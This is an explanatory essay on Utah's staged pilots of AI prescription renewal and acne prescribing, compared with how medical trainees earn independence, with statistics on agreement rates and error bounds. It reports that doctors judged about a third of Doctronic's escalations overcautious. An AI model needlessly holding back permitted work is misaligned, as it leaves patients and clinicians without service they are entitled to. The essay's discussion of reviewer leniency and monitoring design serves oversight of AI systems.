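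The office's fullest account of safety is its status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from about three months after launch. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited anyone, although it had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

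A doctor approved each of these renewals before the patient could collect it, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the system would perform without that review.

### Stricter terms

The office has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed prescriptions in total. That averages little more than one for each of about 190 drugs, so the pilot could have advanced before a doctor had reviewed a single renewal of some drugs. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 reviewed prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The FAQ doesn't define the groups, but if they match the nine or more classes on Doctronic's drug list, the company needs more than 2,000 reviewed prescriptions to get every drug into phase two. Statins could then reach phase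 two well before blood thinners, much as medical trainees gain independence one task at a time.

The office also removed butalbital (a barbiturate found in some headache tablets) and flecainide (a treatment for irregular heart rhythms) from the list.

Later agreements have numerical pass marks. Under one, Legion Health's system renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must agree with doctors on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and over 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. It must hand over the case immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

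In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot that goes beyond renewals. Its app diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Adult patients prove their identity, fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Hard stops require it to halt and hand over the case if the patient is a minor, has severe acne, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has organ impairment or a known reason to avoid a drug.

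ABC News, in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), reports Nolla's three stages as the company describes them. The first stage covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and two doctors independently approve every prescription. In the second, the system prescribes directly for up to 500 more patients over at least eight weeks, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports one doctor in the first stage and daily reviews in the second, but the state's FAQ matches the company's account on both points.

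| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes topical treatments |
| Review before issue | 250 patients in the contract; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
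| Review after that | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' tests, while its 97% would pass Nolla's and fail Legion's. So how a pilot counts disagreements can matter as much as the threshold. The FAQ does not explain how Nolla's pilot will count a case when its two doctors disagree with each other.

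To advance, Nolla must also have missed no hard stops and had no serious adverse events. An agreement rate alone doesn't rule these out, because a system could agree with doctors on 95 patients out of 100 and still prescribe tretinoin to a pregnant woman among the other five.

Nolla can also be moved back to closer supervision. The company must report a serious adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and that report immediately returns every prescription to review by a doctor. The Doctronic contract has no such automatic step. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand more reports and a plan, and can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. The contract doesn't spell out an option to watch the system more closely, which is what a supervisor worried about a medical resident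 usually wants to do.

Nolla's doctors are independent of each other but may not be independent of the company. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the company entered the first stage expecting to pass.

### The dispute over renewals

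The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on the licensing of the state's doctors, wrote to the office on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works.

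The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the office's parent department, replied the same month. It described each agreement as a controlled test of one way of delivering a regulated service, and pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and the board and the office have since set up a working group that comments on new proposals before the office approves them. According to the office's slides, there are about 40 proposals.

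Other critics sided with the board. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the office on 13 May that the state cannot safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative exercise. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

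Much of this argument is about whether a renewal is paperwork or medicine, and Doctronic's proposal describes it as both. The company refers to delegating "repetitive administrative tasks", but also describes an interview that follows a doctor's clinical reasoning step by step. The early results give some support to the board's description of renewal as medicine. The system escalated more than a quarter of requests to a doctor, and doctors agreed with most of those escalations.

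Doctronic reasonably answers that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient at all. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, notes that patients who email for a renewal are asking for unpaid work from people who already have too much of it, and that many long-term prescriptions barely change. Mello thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal. A system that asks every patient about side effects might well be safer than a tired doctor clicking "approve". But the contract sets up no comparison with patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot will mainly show whether doctors agree with the system, not whether patients do better or worse with it.

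In her commentary, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor wins approval for a tool and then changes it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said that most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk, but that one approved use of AI tends to lead quickly to many more. Utah has moved from renewals to first prescriptions in under a year. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

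Sara Gerke, a University of Illinois law professor who co-wrote a piece on the Doctronic pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, questions whether Utah has the authority to do this alone. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that federal law may reserve prescribing for licensed humans. The office says its agreements affect only state law and leave the FDA's authority intact. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That makes enforcement unlikely for now, but the legal question remains open.

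### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilots is issued under the name and licence of a human doctor, the prescriber of record. The office says in the FAQ that this guarantees a practitioner is accountable for each order, and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

The Doctronic contract gives the doctor more protection. The licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor who relies on the system merely by being the named prescriber, provided that she has no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. She reviews the case herself in phase one, but by phase three most prescriptions would carry the name of a doctor who had never seen them, and whom the state had promised not to discipline for that. A supervisor in a teaching hospital has a professional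 reason to be careful about which residents she trusts, because she may have to answer for their mistakes, but this clause removes part of that reason for a doctor relying on Doctronic's system.

Patients keep their usual right to sue, and Doctronic has to cover claims against the state that arise from its work. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. The state's slides list clearer liability terms as one of the improvements to the Doctronic pilot.

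Nobody knows how such a case would go. Mello has called the Doctronic contract murky about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. Courts have had almost no chance to rule on whether the company behind an AI system bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, and she points out that they haven't decided the question.

The office now requires each company to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure itself, before it enrols a patient, so that it can pay if it loses a malpractice claim. Doctronic's 2025 contract has no insurance clause, but the company says it has an AI malpractice policy, which it describes as the first of its kind.

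### Where the pilots stand

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's system was still in phase one, so the phase that worries critics most, in which prescriptions go out unreviewed, had not begun. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would be much looser than the signed contract, which requires a doctor to review every renewal in that phase. The office's list of changes to the contract does not mention a reduction to 10%. Nolla began its first stage in October 2026.

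Doctronic's first year began when the contract was signed, not at launch, and ended on 24 October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's FAQ allows two. On the day the term ended, the FAQ still described any continuation as up to the office and included no decision.

The contract also has no clause that restarts the count of reviewed cases after a model update. Doctronic must follow the methods in its proposal, and amending the proposal requires written approval, but the contract does not specify whether a new model counts as an amendment. The office's slides list checks for model drift among the ideas it wants to explore for long-term regulation, along with a state-monitored "digital residency" for AI systems.

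The system is likely to change, because Doctronic promised in its proposal to include "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and to update the system's guidelines and safety settings regularly. The company has also said publicly that it will not use patient data to train future models, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Both statements could be true if, for example, engineers study the results and adjust the system's instructions by hand, which would still count as learning after deployment.

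Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already raised one such adjustment. He told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found many of its escalations overcautious. The office has said it is in no hurry for this change. If Doctronic eliminated half of the overcautious escalations, the system would approve about 76 of every 100 requests instead of 72, and the additional four would be cases that the earlier version would have escalated. If Doctronic made the change just after a group of drugs had reached 250 prescriptions, the signed contract would not require that group to return to phase one.

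## Judging performance during real work

Utah's pilots judge the system mostly by a doctor's verdict on each of its decisions, while teaching hospitals collect several kinds of evidence about a trainee. A supervisor who only reads a resident's notes doesn't see how she talks to patients, and one who only watches her doesn't learn what she would have done if the case had gone wrong. Educators use the term workplace-based assessment for judging people as they work with real patients. Researchers have measured how noisy this evidence is.

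### Watching, talking and reading the record

Ten Cate and Taylor sort the common tools by what the supervisor does, which is watch, talk or review results.

In a mini-CEX (mini clinical evaluation exercise), the supervisor watches part of an ordinary encounter, such as a resident taking a history, fills in a short form and gives feedback on the spot. DOPS (direct observation of procedural skills) does the same for procedures, sometimes with a video recording. Surgeons observe their trainees anyway because they work at the same operating table, but on a ward supervisors have to set aside time to observe. The trainee also knows she is being watched during these brief observations. Multisource feedback partly makes up for that by collecting the views of nurses, other residents and sometimes patients, who may see her for weeks and when no senior doctor is around.

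Supervisors can use an entrustment-based discussion to assess how a trainee would handle situations she hasn't yet faced. The supervisor checks whether she knows what to do in a task, has the background knowledge, and is aware of the risks and possible complications, and asks what she would do if the patient were unusual or a complication arose. An obstetrics resident may have managed twenty births without ever seeing a baby's shoulder get stuck, so her record can't show how she would handle it. Her answer gives some idea, though knowing the manoeuvres is different from performing them when tired in a real emergency.

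Supervisors can also read what the resident has written, such as discharge letters and entries in patients' records. Some programmes add quality measures, chosen because they depend mainly on her own work and less on the rest of the team's.

### From observations to a decision

A competency committee gathers this material, often on a dashboard, and decides whether to grant standing permission. Ten Cate and Taylor want the committee to see a representative range of cases, consistent performance, and the views of different kinds of people, and to require more evidence for unsupervised work than for work with a supervisor within reach.

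Their objection to adding up counts, or "calculation of competence", applies to any formula that makes the decision for the committee. Suppose two residents both average 3.5 on the five-level scale. One has scored 3 or 4 in every kind of case, while the other has scored 4 or 5 with routine patients and 2 in emergencies. Only a person who reads the forms will see that the second resident shouldn't be alone on a night shift. The committee can also notice that a low score came from a supervisor who gives everyone low scores, or that all the low scores are a year old.

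Formulas change trainees' behaviour as well. *Competency-Based Health Professions Education in Evolution* (Englander, Goldhamer and colleagues, 2026) describes trainees who treat assessment as box-ticking and seek out forms to fill. A resident who needs ten good ratings has an incentive to ask for one after an easy case.

Ten Cate and Taylor's experience is weaker evidence than a trial comparing formulas with committees, and committees are themselves inconsistent. Englander and colleagues describe an American pilot in which trained groups at four medical schools tried to make entrustment decisions about students from whatever evidence their school had. The groups often couldn't decide when nobody had observed the students at work. When they did have observations, the groups varied widely in how many they needed for a given student.

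How often a committee meets may matter too. In *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*, a study from Taiwan, residents had much lower odds of reaching the expected level where committee reviews were less frequent (an odds ratio of 0.41). Because the study was cross-sectional, we can't tell from it whether frequent reviews help residents or whether well-run programmes both review often and train residents well.

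### How much of a rating is about the trainee

A supervisor's rating of a resident depends on the resident, but also on the supervisor, the task, the patient and the day. A generalisability study takes a large set of ratings and estimates how much of their total variance comes from each of these.

The largest recent example is by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*. They analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents by 448 supervisors, from all 35 of Taiwan's accredited programmes in the specialty. The variance divided as follows:

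| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 26.9% | Some residents get higher ratings across supervisors, tasks and settings |
| Supervisor | 10.8% | Some supervisors rate everyone higher |
| Resident and supervisor together | 10.4% | A supervisor rates one resident higher or lower than either one's usual pattern would predict |
| The encounter, plus error | 40.1% | Whatever was particular to that patient and occasion, and everything unexplained |
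| Task, setting and other combinations | about 12% | For example, a task on which residents in general get lower ratings |

So only about a quarter of the variation reflects the resident's general performance. The 40% may partly reflect real differences in how well a resident does from one patient to the next, which ratings should capture. But no two supervisors independently rated the same encounter, so the study can't separate these differences from supervisors' inconsistency. Averaging over many occasions and supervisors reduces the effect of both, which is why the number and spread of observations matter so much.

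Even the quarter of the variance attributed to the resident may be an overestimate of how much individual residents differ. The ratings cover trainees from their third to their seventh year after medical school, and the main model doesn't account for seniority separately, so part of the resident's share presumably reflects her year of training. *Avoid reinventing the wheel*, a study of a clinic assessment form in internal medicine, measured the two effects separately. Training level accounted for 24% of the variance, and differences between residents at the same level for only 6%. Differences between forms for the same resident accounted for 32%. The form could distinguish senior residents from junior ones, which a staff list would also show, but it was poor at distinguishing which of two residents in the same year was ready to work alone.

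Supervisors may be rating seniority rather than performance. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* found that supervisors trusted experienced staff more. The paper points out that the assessors knew whom they were rating and may have been biased by the staff's experience, although researchers usually take such a correlation as a sign that a scale works.

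Adding more questions to the form won't help much. On the internal medicine form, the items agreed closely with one another (a coefficient of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), while the dependability of the scale was only 0.61. Supervisors probably form one overall impression and fill in every box from it.

Supervisors seem to respond to what they see, at least under controlled conditions. In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, 57 raters watched five videos of a resident after hearing good reports of her, bad reports or none. The reports had no overall effect on entrustment ratings, but the ratings differed clearly between videos. For one video, raters who had heard bad reports gave higher scores than those who had heard nothing. With 19 raters in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias.

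### Failure to fail

If this noise were random, nearly all of it would average out, but leniency doesn't because it pushes ratings in one direction. Educators call it "failure to fail" when supervisors pass trainees they think are not good enough. In *Failure to fail*, Rudland and Rennie (2022) describe such supervisors as unwilling or unprepared to report poor performance. The study they comment on found that junior faculty gave fewer low evaluations than senior colleagues, and that low evaluations had become rarer over 15 years. Rudland and Rennie note that clearer goals and earlier feedback may have helped weak trainees improve, so the decline doesn't prove that supervisors became more lenient.

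Some of the reasons are social. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australasia about the discomfort that can lead assessors to withhold bad news. In *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation*, one supervisor explained that trainees are used to high marks and struggle with a lower one even when the case deserves it, so supervisors struggle to give one. Supervisors then rarely use the low end of the entrustment scale.

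Pathologists sometimes examine tissue while the surgeon waits, and *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* tested a form for rating trainees on this work. The average score was 4.72 out of 5, and differences between trainees explained 5% of the variance in scores. Yet when asked on the same form whether the trainee could safely do the procedure independently, assessors answered no in 17 of 73 cases. This gives some support to ten Cate's original question, since supervisors who give almost everyone nearly full marks may still say no when asked directly whether a trainee can work alone.

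Programmes also graduate people whose weaknesses they have recorded. *Longitudinal Reliability of Milestones-Based Learning Trajectories in Family Medicine Residents* followed 3,872 American residents. At the end of training, 1,200 had not reached "ready for unsupervised practice" in professional conduct and accountability. Only 376 of the whole group failed to graduate by then, so most of the 1,200 must have graduated.

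### Do good ratings mean better care?

American researchers have been able to test this because ACGME collects ratings of every resident. These ratings, called Milestones, cover competencies such as medical knowledge and professionalism, usually on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means ready for unsupervised practice. Milestones rate competencies rather than EPAs, but competency committees assign them from much the same evidence.

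In the biggest study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 admissions of older patients. Discouragingly, doctors with high overall ratings had no better results than doctors with low ones on any measure, including deaths, readmissions and length of stay. Certification examination scores did predict results. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand admissions.

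This finding challenges the argument that examinations are too remote from the ward to show who is fit to practise. But the study tested one national rating system, in which most scores probably cluster near the expected level, so it doesn't show that watching doctors at work is useless. All the doctors had completed their training, so the results can't include patients whom supervisors protected by holding a trainee back. Even so, a committee can't assume that its ratings measure what patients care about most.

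Results for surgeons are mixed. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, linked the ratings of 327 vascular surgeons to 4,213 later operations on aortic aneurysms, using the 15 of 31 competencies that experts thought relevant to that operation. In programmes with a low average rating (3.5), each additional point was associated with half the odds of a major complication. In programmes with averages of 3.75 or more, which is at least three-quarters of them, they found no significant link. They suggest that the strict programmes were wary of grade inflation and used the whole scale. If so, leniency lets a few weak trainees through and also makes everyone's ratings uninformative. The estimate for the strict programmes is imprecise, though, and the study includes only the 40% of surgeons whose hospitals contributed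 to the registry of operations. Several of the researchers work for the Accreditation Council, which runs the ratings.

Ratings seem to be better at predicting how doctors behave toward patients. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, compared ratings from six months before graduation with 87,885 patient surveys about 1,349 doctors in their first year of practice. Doctors with higher ratings for professionalism or communication got the best possible answer 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often on every question. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, had already found that doctors with low ratings in the same two areas received more complaints. On the ward, supervisors can see whether a resident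 listens to patients much more easily than they can see whether her patients are slightly more likely to die.

### What the evidence costs

Fernandes, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, reviewed 478 studies of EPAs published up to March 2025. Ten were randomised trials. Only 57 had the effects of introducing EPAs as a main focus, 61 reported trying to validate the assessment tools, and 21 looked at cost-effectiveness. More than half took place at a single centre. The average study scored 53% on the reviewers' quality scale, although newer studies did better. In the twenty years since ten Cate proposed EPAs, their use has grown much faster than the evidence that they produce better doctors.

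The clearest evidence about the burden of assessment comes from Canada, where faculty and programme leaders complained that it was heavy after specialty training moved to Competence by Design. According to Englander and colleagues, the evaluation found several causes. Programmes expected large numbers of observations and relied on them too heavily. Some required trainees to be observed in situations that rarely came up. The software was hard to use, support from institutions varied, and many supervisors and residents saw little value in the assessments. Programmes that already assessed trainees every day coped much better. *Understanding Emotions Impacted by New Assessment Mandates Implemented in Medical Education* cites early reports of anxiety, frustration and worry among both residents and faculty.

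Canada responded with a revision, CBD 2.0, which turned the required numbers of observations into flexible targets, gave written comments priority over scores, and added low-stakes occasions for supervisors to coach trainees. Better software can also help. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a phone app that lets a supervisor complete a useful assessment in little over a minute, although the app doesn't reduce the time needed to observe the trainee.

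### Silent running, and review before or after

The first three stages proposed for the agent that answers patients' messages would each give the clinic a different kind of evidence.

In silent running, a nurse answers as usual without seeing the agent's draft, and someone compares the two replies later. This puts no patient at risk, and the nurse can't copy the agent. The comparison takes work because two differently worded replies may both be fine. The agent also can't ask a patient to clarify something without the patient noticing, so a system like Doctronic's, which interviews people, could hardly run silently at all.

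In prospective review, the nurse checks each draft before it goes out, and her edits show what she thought was wrong. But she reads the agent's answer before forming her own, so it may influence her judgment.

In retrospective review, the reviewer sees the reply after it has been sent. She can sometimes learn what happened next, for example that the patient came to the emergency department two days later, and this is the most direct evidence available about the agent's own work. But patients bear the risk of any errors until the review. The reviewer also has an incentive to be lenient, because if she objects, someone has to ring the patient and correct the advice. She may therefore accept a borderline reply that she would have edited before it was sent.

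A clinic learns most by using all three in turn and comparing the results. If nurses' own replies differ from the agent's on 15% of messages during silent running, but the nurses then reject only 3% of its drafts, many of the differences may have been matters of taste, or the nurses may have stopped checking carefully. To find out which, the clinic can ask people to judge the replies that differed without telling them which came from the agent.

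### Agreement is not correctness

Most schemes for staged permission, including Utah's, count how often the reviewer endorses the system's decision. This agreement rate mixes up three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The agreement rate is then

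*A* = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Two systems can have the same agreement rate even if one lets far more errors reach patients. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewers catch half of the errors and reject 2% of the good decisions. Another system is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors and reject 5% of the good decisions. Both have an agreement rate of about 93%, but uncaught errors make up 5% of the first system's decisions and only 0.2% of the second's.

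By this formula, a flawless system reviewed by the second group would score 95% and fail the test Utah set for Legion Health, which requires over 98%. A poor system can pass the same test if its reviewers approve nearly everything. Raising the threshold therefore favors systems with lenient reviewers as well as good systems, unless someone also assesses the reviewers.

Reviewers are likely to miss errors. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research showing that patients and clinicians overestimate confident, well-written answers from language models, even when the answers are inaccurate or unsafe. A medical supervisor can notice when a resident hesitates and look more closely, but an agent may write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Errors also become rarer as the agent improves, which makes it harder for reviewers to keep looking for them.

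The reviewer and the system can also make the same mistake. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent and the nurse may both rely on it and conclude that her potassium result is nothing to worry about. Because they agree, the clinic records a success. Further reviews using the same list will not reveal the problem, and somebody would have to ask the patient what she takes.

Disagreements can make the system look worse than it is. When a doctor rejects the system's advice, the agreement rate falls even if the doctor is the one who missed something. Doctors in Utah called about a third of Doctronic's escalations overcautious, and it's impossible to tell from the published figures whether they were right. A fairer method is to have a panel review disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the system. The panel would also review a random sample of undisputed cases,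 since the doctor and the system can make the same mistake.

A clinic can estimate how well its reviewers work by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows. Some contain an error, which gives *c*, and some don't, which gives *f*. It can then work backwards to the system's error rate:

*e* = (1 − *A* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

With the first group of reviewers and an agreement rate of 93.2%, the formula recovers the true figure of 10%. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, *c* comes out too high and the system looks safer than it is. The clinic must also make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient. Reviewers who know about the scheme may read more carefully, which would be a useful side effect.

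Even a corrected error rate gives every error the same weight, so a clinic would still need a separate condition like Nolla's rule on missed hard stops. Zabolotnii and colleagues argue for selective verification, in which reviewers concentrate on findings where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What logs and replay make possible

In some respects an agent is easier to assess than a resident. The clinic can keep every message, draft and correction, whereas a resident's file contains only the encounters somebody had time to watch. The clinic can then review cases at random, or all those involving kidney tests in people over 80. This avoids the bias that arises when residents ask for ratings after cases that went well.

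Engineers can also repeat a case with an AI agent, which no teaching hospital can do with a real patient. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the encounter from the supervisor's inconsistency because each encounter had only one rating. If ten nurses rate the same reply from an agent and disagree, the variation must come from the nurses. Engineers can also give the same version of the agent the same message twenty times, with the same stored memory. If its answers vary, the agent is inconsistent. Zabolotnii and colleagues call this kind of consistency repeatability, a term from the science of measurement. A repeatable thermometer, for example, gives the same reading each time in the same water.

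Replay works less well for conversations. If the agent asks a different question the second time, the recording contains no answer, and a simulated patient's answer is only a guess. Even a complete log can lack the most important fact, for example that the patient didn't understand the reply and gave up.

The entrustment-based discussion doesn't transfer easily either. A supervisor can ask an agent the four questions and will probably get excellent answers, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about what careful clinicians do. The answers only show what the model can say about the task, so the clinic has to send the agent staged messages to find out what it would do.

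Failure to fail takes a different form with AI agents. Reviewers don't have to give a low rating to a person, so the personal discomfort that supervisors describe largely disappears. But if reviewers work for the company that sells the agent, as Doctronic's do, a low rating may cost their employer money.

The amount of reading is the hardest practical problem. Canadian supervisors struggled to complete short forms about a few residents, and an agent can produce more replies in a day than a nurse can read in a week. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite studies in which doctors spent considerable time checking even well-written AI reports because they remained responsible for them. They propose a hierarchy of models to reduce this work, but report no experiment testing it. Cheap models would sort the cases, stronger ones would look for discrepancies, and the strongest would examine doubtful or risky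 cases. A person would review only cases that remained unresolved or could lead to serious harm.

Showing reviewers only the replies that other models found suspicious would save a great deal of reading, but it would also change what the reviewers' verdicts mean. They might disagree with the agent on many of these replies even if its ordinary work were excellent. They would also never see an error that the agent and the checking models all made, so the clinic would still need people to read a random sample of the replies that no model had flagged.

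## How many supervised cases are enough

Supervised cases let a medical trainee practice and give her supervisors evidence of her competence. For an AI agent that stays the same from one case to the next, they provide only evidence. Both trainees and agents need a minimum number of cases, and medicine has often set it too low.

### The 140-colonoscopy rule

For years, American guidelines recommended that trainees in gastroenterology perform at least 140 colonoscopies, in which the doctor steers a camera through the large bowel. A basic test of skill is whether the trainee can complete the examination without help. Researchers at one veterans' hospital reviewed 770 colonoscopies that 11 trainees performed in 2007 and 2008. After 140 procedures, none of the trainees was completing 90% of cases independently, and it took 500 procedures for all of them to reach that rate.

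That study was small, but other evidence also suggests that 140 was too few. The average American trainee needs about 250 colonoscopies to reach the same 90%, and in Britain only 40% of trainees were competent after the recommended 200. In 2017 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy raised its minimum to 270, after which a programme may begin to assess competence.

A higher number doesn't solve the problem, because a rule of 500 would hold back quick learners for months. Programmes can measure results instead. *Training to competency in colonoscopy* describes how the Mayo Clinic scored 41 trainees on 4,103 procedures, then drew a learning curve and set a minimum score for each skill. The choice of result matters too, because trainees at the veterans' hospital became faster and completed more examinations between their first and third years but were no better at finding adenomas,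 the growths that can turn into cancer.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a doctor reviews *n* of an agent's decisions and finds no failures, where a failure is whatever the committee has decided to count. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, the share of decisions it would get wrong over a very long run. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − *p*, so if the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is

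(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a rate of 1%. To find the highest rate it leaves plausible, set the expression equal to a small probability *α*, usually 0.05, and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in such a trial was harmed.

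| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (*α* = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The rows for 250 and 1,250 cases match the ends of Doctronic's first two phases. Doctronic rated its system's early disagreements with doctors no higher than "minor-to-moderate" risk. If none of the first 250 cases exceeded that rating, more serious errors could still be occurring in as many as one case in 84. If none of the first 1,250 did, the limit would be one in 418.

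Drug regulators use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients and calculated the same limit as in the table, 2.4 liver problems per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems among these patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Utah would face the same difficulty if it counted patients' illnesses instead of doctors' verdicts, because some people on blood thinners will bleed however well their renewals are managed.

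The formula is easy to apply to the wrong *n*. Nolla's acne system must miss no hard stops among its first 100 patients, but only patients who have a hard-stop condition, such as pregnancy, can reveal a missed one. If ten of the 100 have one, a perfect record is compatible with missing 26% of hard stops, rather than the 3% calculated from all 100 patients. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each medication group. If a group contains 20 equally popular drugs, each has about 12 reviewed cases, and a clean record on 12 leaves a failure rate of 22% plausible. Pooling the drugs gives a tighter limit only if we assume that the system handles all of them about equally well.

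The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription. The system may get all three right because the patient is simple to treat, or all three wrong because it misinterpreted her kidney disease. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prescriptions per patient and *ρ* is how strongly results for the same patient are correlated, from 0 to 1. With two prescriptions per patient and *ρ* at 0.5, 250 prescriptions count as about 167 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.8%.

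### Records with some failures

A system can pass a 95% agreement threshold without showing that its true agreement rate is above 95%. Suppose doctors agree with a system on 238 of 250 cases, or 95.2%. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 92% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%, the system would need agreement on at least 244 of the 250 cases.

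Fierce Healthcare doesn't give the size of Doctronic's sample. If the 91% agreement came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

One can also ask how often a pass mark lets the wrong systems through. Legion Health's pass mark of over 98% allows at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. The chance of passing depends on the true rate:

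| True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 97% | 13% |

So a system good enough to pass fails about one time in nine, and a system a point below the mark still has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If a company could try again with a new batch of 250, a system with a true rate of 97% would have an even chance of passing within five attempts. According to the Utah office's FAQ, a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but the pass mark is meaningful only if somebody also limits the retries.

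### Testing after every case

Requiring a fixed number of cases can be wasteful. If an agent fails 15 of its first 30 cases, there is no need to review the other 220 of a planned 250. But a clinic that checks the running percentage every day and stops as soon as it looks good gives the agent a new chance to pass by luck each day. The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, allows a check after every case while controlling the risk of error.

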